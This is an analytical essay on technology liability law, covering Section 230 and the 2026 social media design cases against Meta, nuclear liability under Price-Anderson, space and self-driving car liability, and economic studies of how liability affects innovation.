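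In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawsuit to proceed over a Snapchat filter that printed a user's speed on a photograph or video. Three young men had died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 mph, left the road and hit a tree. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged teenagers to drive fast. The claim did not depend on any user's post, so the court held that Section 230 did not bar it. The argument resembles the crashworthiness claims that courts began to allow against carmakers in the 1960s.

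Recommendations are harder to classify. TikTok's software showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "blackout challenge", and she died trying it. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, outside Section 230. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) takes the opposite view. Choosing what to show people is a large part of publishing, which favours Techdirt's reading, but CompuServe did not select *Rumorville* for particular readers the way a company selects a video for a particular child. The Mass Law Blog describes the resulting line between claims about content, which courts still bar, and claims about design, which they increasingly allow.

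Massachusetts's highest court gave the design argument its fullest support so far in April 2026. The state had sued Meta, which owns Instagram, alleging that Instagram enabled about forty kinds of notification by default, played an endless stream of posts, offered some posts for only 24 hours so that teenagers would fear missing them, and rewarded users unpredictably, like a slot machine, with a deliberate delay before new posts appeared. The court assumed these allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. It held in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 protects a company from liability for harm done by its users' content, but that the state was complaining about Meta's own conduct.

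Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, objects in his blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits the section in Massachusetts and may have eliminated it there. The privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the state, welcomed the decision in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026). One way to judge between them is to ask whether a claim would survive if every post were harmless. Part of the Massachusetts case passes this test, because a teenager can lose sleep to endless cookery videos. A claim that software steered a child towards sexual material passes less easily, because the harm depends on what other people posted.

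Companies also want to avoid the cost of a trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's and TikTok's appeals against rulings that had let claims proceed. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses an early motion must usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The drafting history supported this reading, because the phrase Meta relied on entered the bill among what the legislators called "minor modifications". More than 3,000 federal lawsuits could continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The digital rights group EFF warns that online services will respond to weak legal threats by removing speech or closing their forums. That danger is greatest for small services, but they can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a claim at the outset. The judge in the Meta litigation dismissed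 some claims about particular features at that stage.

### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

The first case of this kind to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. After a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found in March 2026 that Meta's and YouTube's negligence had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

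Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but if each of the about 3,000 federal claims brought the same amount, the total would be $18 billion. Many claimants would get much less or lose, because each has to prove that the platforms, rather than other troubles in adolescence, caused the injury.

New Mexico built its case around Meta's conduct for the same reason as Massachusetts. The state's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026), explains that the state deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law at $5,000 each, or $375 million. In August a judge held that the platforms were a public nuisance, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and imposed new protections for minors, including a limit of 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders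 new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Section 230 has never protected a company's own false statements, and Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports another New Mexico judge's decision in a separate case about Meta's lies to the public over data privacy.

The largest payment over young users came from a settlement. A federal trial of claims by 29 states began in Oakland on 18 August, and eight days later Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) puts the payment at a minimum of $12.1 billion over ten years, with $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections. Under the terms described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney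 General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 face a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Even the full $17.1 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, so the limits on use may matter more to the company than the money. The money goes to the states, not directly to injured teenagers.

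Meta still wants the Supreme Court to restore a broader immunity. Meta argued in its *Application for Extension of Time* (2026) that several courts had read Section 230 more broadly than the Massachusetts court did, and in August it asked the justices to review that court's decision (MLex, 2026). It filed its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in a similar Nevada case the same month. Both states then joined the settlement, which may leave the justices nothing to decide in either case.

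More than 1,600 school districts have also sued. Breathitt County in Kentucky settled in May 2026, shortly before its trial. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) criticises the district's agreement with Google for entrenching Google's products in its schools and releasing the company from responsibility for future harm. If other districts copy these terms, the lawsuits will have strengthened the position of one of the defendants.

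### An early statute or early deployment?

Thirty years after Congress granted platforms immunity, someone in Kenneth Zeran's position would still have no claim against AOL for leaving the posts up. Companies have begun to pay for harm that courts attribute to a product's design, but the verdicts can still be appealed and the largest payment came from a settlement.

Conditions have also changed since 1995, when Congress was thinking about libel and indecency on message boards. The platforms are now among the richest companies in the world, and the people they may harm include a large share of all children. The difficulty of judging complaints about individual posts has changed much less, so there is still a serious case for immunity from libel claims. The case for immunity is weaker for notifications and endless feeds.

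It is harder to show that the industry kept the rule in place. Platforms have lobbied for it, but civil liberties groups also defend it, and Democrats and Republicans have opposite complaints about it, which would obstruct reform even without lobbyists. In 2018 Congress passed an exception that most of the industry had at first opposed, though Facebook and some other companies later supported it. In 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that platforms should have to earn immunity by running adequate systems for removing unlawful content. A very large company can afford such systems more easily than its smaller rivals.

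Congress enacted the immunity before most of the uses it now covers existed, so deployment can explain little about the original choice. CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL supported the amendment, but it did not secure their position, and none is a major platform today. That counts against Dickinson's view that early statutes entrench the companies already in the market, at least when a statute protects a whole activity. The broad wording mattered more, because "interactive computer service" described Instagram in 2010 just as well as it had described a message board in 1996.

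Without Section 230, American courts would probably have settled on something like *Cubby*. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court held under ordinary defamation law, without relying on the statute, that Prodigy was not the publisher of its users' messages. *Stratton Oakmont* would not have remained good law in New York for long. The statute's lasting effect, as the *Zeran* court interpreted it, was to protect a company that knew about a libel and left it up.

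Copyright shows why Congress gave platforms immunity from some claims and not others. Within three years, it wrote two rules for the same companies. Record labels and film studios were organised and had lawyers in Washington, so Congress required platforms to remove infringing files on request. Future victims of libel and harassment were scattered and did not know one another, which in Olson's theory makes organising difficult, so they received no equivalent right. Both rules have lasted, so their survival owes less to which side they favoured than to how rarely Congress can agree to reopen a general statute.

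Deployment has had a clearer effect in the design cases, where courts have declined to apply the statute. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who ordered the New Mexico reforms, did not restrict endless scrolling, autoplay or recommendations. He reasoned that because other platforms use the same features, banning them only at Meta would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Similarly, the time limits in Meta's settlement with the states become stricter only if rival platforms accept them too.

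## Cases where the rules came first

The Price-Anderson Act, which set liability rules for nuclear power in the United States, became law on 2 September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Britain wrote liability rules for self-driving cars before anyone could buy one. Governments agreed on liability rules for space fifteen years after the first satellite, but before any satellite had done serious damage on the ground. If deployment makes liability rules hard to change, rules written in advance should be easier to revise. Few serious accidents have tested these rules, so there is more evidence about how long they last than about how well they work.

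### How Price-Anderson works

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress invited private companies to build reactors. They hesitated because one bad accident could produce claims far larger than any insurance they could buy. As Chief Justice Burger later recounted in a Supreme Court opinion, electricity companies and the makers of reactor parts said at hearings in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part unless Congress limited their liability.

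The Price-Anderson Act limited liability for a nuclear accident and guaranteed that money would be available up to that limit. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) describe the original terms in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the nuclear regulator. A reactor's owner had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was $60 million. If an accident cost the public more than that, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million. Nobody owed anything beyond the total of $560 million.

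The Act also channels claims to the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve causes a release of radiation, the victims can claim from the owner without working out who was to blame. The owner's cover also protects the designer and the valve maker, so a valve maker that earned a few thousand dollars from the sale doesn't risk ruin. Since 1966 owners have had to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims need to prove only that the radiation injured them and what the injury cost.

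In 1975 Congress began to move the cost from taxpayers to the industry. If an accident uses up the private insurance, every owner of a large reactor must contribute, including owners with no connection to the accident. At first, each owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. Every new reactor enlarged this pool and reduced the government's share, which fell to zero in November 1982 when the eightieth large reactor received its licence.

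| Date | Private insurance | Payments by all reactor owners | Federal government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| Late 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | none | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and are based on 95 reactors each paying the maximum of $158 million plus a 5 per cent surcharge. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would share the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims would wait about two years for the last of the money.

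The cap limits total compensation, so each victim's share depends on how many other people the accident harms. If 10,000 people each lost $1 million, they could all recover in full. If 100,000 people each lost that much, the fund would cover about 16 cents of each dollar, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide the rest. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 law journal note, also objects that owners set nothing aside for the pool, so the price of nuclear electricity doesn't reflect the risk. The private layer is cheap too, costing a single-reactor site about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

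### A ten-year measure

Congress meant the Act to expire in 1967, by which time it expected insurers to know more about reactors, but has renewed it in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The latest renewal, part of a spending bill, runs to the end of 2065.

The most serious legal challenge came from people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. A federal trial judge agreed that the liability cap was unconstitutional because the figure bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in exchange. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that any ceiling would be arbitrary when the risks were so uncertain, and that Congress had promised to take whatever further action a disaster required. He added that the risk of bankruptcy after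 a meltdown gave owners enough reason to be careful.

To gain the right to sue, the neighbours had to show that the Act harmed them, which meant persuading the courts that Duke would probably not finish the plants without the cap. But this also showed that Congress had a rational reason for the cap.

The evidence that Duke needed the liability cap came largely from company executives, who had an interest in saying so. They may still have been right, since in 1957 insurers had no experience of reactor accidents and no company had to build a reactor.

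A year after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They paid evacuees' living expenses in advance and later covered lost wages for more than 600 people and families. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

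This shows the system can pay small claims quickly, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a disaster. The regulator decided the accident was not severe enough to trigger the waiver of defences, and a judge dismissed about 2,000 health claims in 1996 for lack of evidence. No American accident has yet cost more than the site's private insurance. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion.

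### Why the Act survived

Reactors take many years to plan, so companies needed to know the liability rules long before a plant opened. A White House memorandum from December 1975, held by the Ford Presidential Library, gives this as the reason for renewing the Price-Anderson Act nearly two years before it was due to expire. A lapse would have affected only new reactors, because a reactor that already has the Act's protection keeps it for as long as it operates.

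Ordinary home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so households depend on the Act's fund. European governments began adopting similar rules in 1960, and the United States later joined a treaty that requires each member to have such a compensation system. Congress could still change the details, but abandoning the system would breach the treaty.

By the 1980s some critics of nuclear power also wanted to keep the Price-Anderson Act. Without it, if an accident destroyed a utility's main asset and bankrupted the company, victims might have had only $160 million of private insurance to claim from. The Act's cap on liability still protected reactor owners, but ending the Act would also have taken away the compensation pool that Congress had added.

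The nuclear industry's decline complicates the argument that the liability cap was a subsidy it no longer needed. According to the 1990 note, companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, the peak year, and cancelled 75 between 1978 and 1985. Costs had soared and demand for electricity had slowed. Price-Anderson was in force throughout, so it was not enough to keep the industry growing, but companies might still have refused to build without it.

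The renewal dates made the Price-Anderson Act easier to improve. Congress used them to create the pool, raise the cap from $560 million to about $7 billion in 1988, and link the owners' payments to inflation. The Warsaw treaty on air passengers had no expiry date, and its cap shrank in real terms for decades. In a draft, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended renewing Price-Anderson for only ten years so that Congress could reconsider it as new kinds of reactor appeared. Congress renewed it for forty years, giving up several of those opportunities.

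The $560 million liability cap that Congress set in 1957 still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, including new designs. It was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars when it was set. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The plant would need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government would pay for damages beyond that, up to a total of $560 million. The plant's owner would contribute nothing to the pool.

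### When a satellite falls

The countries that launched satellites wrote much stricter rules for themselves. Under the space liability convention of 1972, a "launching state" must pay for harm its object causes to people or property on the ground, or to aircraft in flight, without proof of fault and with no cap. A launching state is any country that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or site. If two satellites collide in orbit, the claimant must prove fault. Claims go to a government even when a private company launched the object, which is another form of channelling.

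Only governments can make claims, though they can do so on behalf of their citizens. If negotiations fail, either side can call for a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

The one notable test began on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area of snow and tundra. Nobody was hurt, but Canadian and American teams searched for the debris for months. Canada spent nearly C$14 million and claimed C$6 million, leaving out costs it would have had anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

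Three years later, Canada recovered about 21 cents for each dollar it had spent, even though the written rule made liability strict and unlimited. The convention may have strengthened Canada's negotiating position, but Canada also relied on general international law, and the settlement did not mention the convention. Governments can give up part of a claim for diplomatic reasons, which an injured person suing a company would not do.

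The convention also excludes claims by the launching state's own citizens. In March 2024, a piece of equipment discarded from the International Space Station went through the roof of a family's house in Naples, Florida. The family had to ask NASA for compensation under American law, whereas a Canadian family could have claimed through its government under the convention's strict liability rule.

Governments have not amended the convention, even though private companies now launch most satellites. The United States covered private launches in a separate 1988 law that closely resembles Price-Anderson. The launch company buys insurance up to a limit, and the government promises to cover a further amount if Congress provides the money. Congress set that promise to expire after five years but has repeatedly extended it.

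### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a car's insurer pay when the car causes an accident while driving itself. If such a car runs into a cyclist because its software misreads a junction, the cyclist claims from the car's insurer, as after any other crash, and does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat can claim too, although ordinary motor insurance does not pay drivers for injuries they cause themselves.

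An insurer can, however, refuse to pay a policyholder who altered the software without permission or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. A person also has no claim if the sole cause of the crash was their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when that was plainly inappropriate.

The Act applied only to vehicles on an official list, and the list was empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which replaced the list with a system of authorisation. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The insurer still pays victims first. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

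Parliament could change its scheme easily in 2024 because nobody had yet built a business around it. This supports the view that deployment, more than enactment, makes liability rules hard to change. The scheme also leaves open whether the manufacturer ultimately pays. To recover what it paid the cyclist, an insurer has to win a case against the manufacturer under product liability law, which the Law Commission is reviewing. If insurers usually lose those cases, motorists will pay for software failures through their premiums.

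### America lets the lawsuits follow

Most American states let companies put automated vehicles on the road and left liability largely to existing law. Florida is one exception, and shields the original makers of converted cars from liability. A 2016 Michigan law requires a manufacturer running an automated taxi fleet under its terms to assume liability when the driving system is at fault. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

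Tesla's Autopilot has produced the best-known cases. It steers and controls speed, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road, and that warning was its main defence. Juries in two California cases found for Tesla in 2023. In April 2024 it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer whose car steered into a motorway barrier in 2018.

Tesla's first big defeat concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing one of the two people standing beside it, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring the other, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share was about $43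 million, to which the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Within weeks Tesla settled two other suits over fatal crashes. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The families, who had settled with McGee before the trial, waited more than six years for that verdict. The British statute would not have helped them, because a car that needs constant supervision does not count as driving itself. In Britain they would have claimed from McGee's insurer, and drivers there must carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people. Florida does not require most drivers to carry any. An American victim's case against the manufacturer can matter more partly because the driver's insurance covers less.

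Regulators had more influence than courts on the outcome of the worst robotaxi case so far. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, so no court decided how to divide the loss between the company and the human driver, who had fled. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not told officials everything about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

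Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has faced few injury claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported in 2024 that its cars had led to two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, whereas human drivers would have led to about 26 over the same distance. Waymo helped write the study, but if the true figure is anywhere near this, courts will take a long time to build up precedents about driverless cars.

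### A regime for a future fleet

Some scholars want a new liability system for American roads before driverless cars become common. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, model theirs on workers' compensation because it replaced lawsuits, which were inadequate for handling industrial injuries. They would keep the present rules until a quarter of all vehicles were highly automated. Manufacturers would then pay into a fund that compensated anyone injured in an accident arising from the operation of such a vehicle, without requiring proof of a defect.

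Under Abraham and Rabin's proposal, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car that skidded on ice would collect from a fund even if no software could have prevented the accident. They argue that manufacturers will be best placed to prevent accidents once people no longer drive. They would cap damages, and suggest that public subsidies could offset the extra cost if it discouraged companies from making safer cars.

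Ellen Bublick, reviewing the article in Jotwell, points out that bad weather and badly designed roads will still cause crashes, and that it will often be hard to tell which accidents a vehicle caused. She also notes that the plan is old, since scholars have long proposed making businesses pay for the accidents their activities cause. Finally, she questions whether anyone can design the best rules before the technology is in regular use on the streets.

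Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robotics, argued in his reply, *Commuting to Mars* (2019), that driverless technology had not arrived in the form planners expected. Events since then have largely supported him. Private owners have bought cars that still need a driver's attention, while companies run fully driverless taxis in a limited number of cities. Abraham and Rabin had pictured the whole fleet moving steadily towards automation. Their proposed fund would start only when a quarter of America's vehicles, more than 70 million, were automated. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025, so the fund would not start for a very long time, even in cities where robotaxis were common.

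Britain had the same difficulty. In 2023 its government approved a Ford system, the first in Britain to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Drivers must still watch the road, so the 2018 Act did not cover the system and the old rules applied.

Abraham and Rabin's trigger is still a useful idea. It would let companies know in advance that liability will move to them, and give lawmakers time to learn before it does. A trigger tied to driverless miles in each state would suit robotaxis better than one tied to the national fleet. But by the time it was reached, the companies due to pay would be large enough to lobby for a postponement.

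### Did the order make a difference?

In nuclear power, writing the rules first made lock-in happen earlier. The industry hardly existed in 1957 and had no plants or customers to defend, but it had leverage because Congress badly wanted reactors and companies could refuse to build them. Vaccine makers later had the same kind of leverage when they threatened to leave the market. Once reactors were running, the long planning times, the protection already granted and the treaty made the Price-Anderson Act harder to abandon.

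Congress did tighten the nuclear liability law. Reactor owners now provide about $16 billion of cover, part of which taxpayers once provided. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) counts such pooled payments among possible models for compensating harm done by AI. But the liability cap remains. No serious attempt to remove it has come close to succeeding, and the industry still describes it as a condition of building new plants.

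The space convention has lasted more than fifty years without an industry to defend it. The governments that wrote it are also liable under it, and they have had to pay very little. The largest claim was settled through diplomacy for half the amount sought. Nuclear owners might have accepted unlimited liability more readily if they could have settled their largest claim on similar terms.

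## What statistical studies find when liability rules change

Nobody could test the electricity companies' claim that they needed a liability cap to build reactors, because every later American commercial reactor was covered by one. Economists can test such claims when a legal change affects some products but not similar ones. Suppose patents on heart valves fall from 100 to 90 a year after a wave of lawsuits, while patents on other medical devices rise by 20 per cent. Without the lawsuits, valve patents would probably have risen to 120, so the estimated effect is a fall of 25 per cent. This estimate is reliable only if patents in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

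### Liability and invention

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, when firms paid very different amounts for liability insurance. Firms with higher liability costs generally did more research. At the average level of cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4 per cent of its sales on research spent 4.6 per cent. At very high costs, liability reduced research spending. The extra research went more into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to make their products safer. But inventive companies also sell unfamiliar products, which insurers may charge more to cover, so research may also have raised liability costs.

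*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) compares medical-device patenting in American states with and without caps on "non-economic" damages, such as those for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states changed their rules on these caps. Nine of them did so more than once, sometimes because a court had struck down the cap. While a cap was in force, inventors in the state filed about 14 per cent fewer medical-device patents than expected based on states without caps, or about four fewer a year in a typical state. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall in the same way.

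Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make a bad outcome less likely, and that a cap on damages weakens this demand. The fall in patenting was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry. Caps had no detectable effect on the most cited patents, so they may have discouraged few of the most valuable inventions.

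The study is less clear about whose liability mattered. Galasso and Luo argued that federal law already protected device makers from state claims, so the caps could only have changed the liability of doctors. But that protection covers only devices that pass the FDA's strictest review, and the great majority of new devices take an easier route. Most of the caps applied to all injury claims, so they probably reduced the makers' liability too.

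An example shows why the effect can reverse at high levels. A company earns $1 million a year from a product before paying claims. A safer design would cost $250,000 a year and halve the claims.

| Yearly claims under the old design | Profit with the old design | Profit with the safer design | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $550,000 | Keep the old design |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 | Adopt the safer design |
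| $1.6 million | −$600,000 | −$50,000 | Stop selling |

Whether liability is high depends on how much the company earns from the product. A company that earns $5,000 a year from a product will drop it over a liability that a company earning $1 million a year would hardly notice.

### Suppliers who left the implant market

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in all. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but defending them took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It stopped selling material for permanent implants. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers in the same years. In an industry survey, about 60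 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly for fear of being sued.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on other kinds of implant, such as heart valves and artificial joints, with patents on devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. To check whether patients had simply lost confidence in implants, Galasso and Luo also looked at foreign inventors, who faced similar demand but could buy from foreign suppliers. American implant patents fell relative to foreign inventors' implant patents too.

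Patents on polymers did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The lawsuits targeted the suppliers and drove them out of the implant market, but the harm fell on implant makers and their patients. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that leaves out any injuries the devices would have caused. The study also relies on a single shock, and it is hard to know how often other industries depend in this way on suppliers with so little to gain.

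In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making an implant. The number of implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later. It did not rise above its old level, so companies had probably abandoned some inventions instead of postponing them.

### Light aircraft

American sales of private and other small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute the fall to liability expenses, which rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying old planes instead, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to build planes at home, and these crash more often. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest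 rates, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales.

Before 1994, aircraft manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had ever made, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product-liability claims against makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. A new part has its own 18-year period, which starts when the part is installed.

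*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studies this rule because a maker can do little to change a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents change when the plane reaches that age, pilots and owners must have changed what they do. An earlier version (2008) compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the Act. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent for the older planes, from roughly 0.74 to 0.66 per cent. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same decline. The effect disappeared when the economists repeated the test as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987. The published estimate was 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

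Owners who could no longer sue the maker retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, so some of the fall in accidents came from less flying rather than safer flying. Pilots were also more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. The most direct comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, showed a decline in accidents of about 15 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

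Tabarrok calls the Act a win for both industry and safety, and notes that pilots and owners supported it. Passengers are a harder case because someone hurt in a 20-year-old plane also loses the claim against its maker, and may have had no say in how the pilot flew. The study cannot show whether makers design new planes less carefully now that they know their liability will end, because its method depends on holding the design fixed.

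This result links lower liability to fewer accidents, while the damage-cap result links it to fewer inventions. The two are compatible because manufacturers' liability is most likely to improve safety where the user has little control over the danger. A pilot can prevent many crashes, but a patient on an operating table can do nothing about the equipment.

### Vaccines before and after 1986

Vaccine manufacturers that feared lawsuits could raise prices to cover the cost, and higher prices might lead families to vaccinate fewer children. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of American children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. The estimate depends on how much of the price rise was due to liability.

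Companies also had other reasons to leave the market. Vaccine makers have high fixed costs and sell to a few large buyers, so competition on price and quality tends to leave only one or two producers of each vaccine. Danzon and Pereira, in *Vaccine Supply Effects of Regulation and Competition*, find that the pattern of exits supports this explanation. Lawsuits may still have contributed, but the finding weakens any argument that treats each exit as proof of liability's effect.

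The 1986 Act, which moved most vaccine injury claims from the courts to a federal fund, let economists study what happened when liability fell. Finkelstein (2003), in *Health Policy and Technological Change*, counted new clinical trials of vaccines from 1983 to 1999 and compared the trend for diseases covered by the fund with the trend for up to 26 other diseases. The fund added about 0.8 trials a year for each covered disease, from a starting level of roughly half a trial a year. Policies that enlarged the market for hepatitis B and influenza vaccines had about twice the effect.

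The extra trials were of vaccines for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus. Trials of polio vaccine and of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not increase, so the average is less reliable than it looks. Finkelstein also found no rise in patents or animal testing. Companies seem to have brought forward vaccines they already knew how to make rather than looked for fundamentally new ones.

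Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, followed 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 and found that the 1986 liability reform increased the number of doses companies distributed. Cover under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased doses three to six times as much as the reform did, and they estimated that only Medicare cover increased development overall. They found that the reform led to more trials only for vaccines with a single maker.

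Both studies took their trials from the same annual publication, so their results differ because they compared different years and vaccines. Finkelstein's data run four years longer, which gave trials more time to accumulate. Both studies have few cases to work with because the 1986 Act at first covered only four groups of vaccines. Kim and colleagues also point to the tax that pays for the fund. From 1988 to 1992 it was $4.56 on a DTP dose, more than half of the $8 a dose that makers had been setting aside for lawsuits.

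### Medical devices during a lawsuit

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; published in a journal in 2026), the largest recent study, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, with more than 215,000 claims between them. In a typical year without litigation, a company had about a 37 per cent chance of applying to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent.

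Rivals selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, though the drop was about half as large. The effect did not spread to the defendants' other products, and it ended soon after the cases did. Patenting did not fall, and safety-related patents became more common during the lawsuits. The drop in new products is therefore real but narrow, and smaller than the usual complaint that American liability stifles innovation would suggest.

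Dangerous devices may attract lawsuits and also be hard to improve, so more lawsuits could coincide with fewer new products even if the lawsuits weren't the cause. To address this, Galasso and Luo used the fact that between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let some companies report device problems to a database that the public could not see. Lawyers look for cases in the public reports, so hidden problems led to fewer lawsuits. Using only the differences in litigation that came from this secrecy, Galasso and Luo still found that more lawsuits led to fewer new products.

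Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of death and injury, and a smaller share of their problem reports were serious. Without data on how many patients used each device, it is hard to be sure the newer devices were safer. Doctors may have used them less, or on healthier patients.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that when a regulator requires more testing than the fear of lawsuits would prompt, liability raises a product's price without making it safer. That may be true of new drugs. It fits most medical devices less well, because under an easier review a maker mainly has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so liability can do more to improve safety.

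### The cost of changing a rule late

These studies all examine changes in liability that came after companies had been selling aircraft, vaccines or implants for decades. The results are therefore better evidence about correcting a rule late than about leaving it open at the start. They help estimate K, the cost in the earlier example of imposing liability on an industry already in business.

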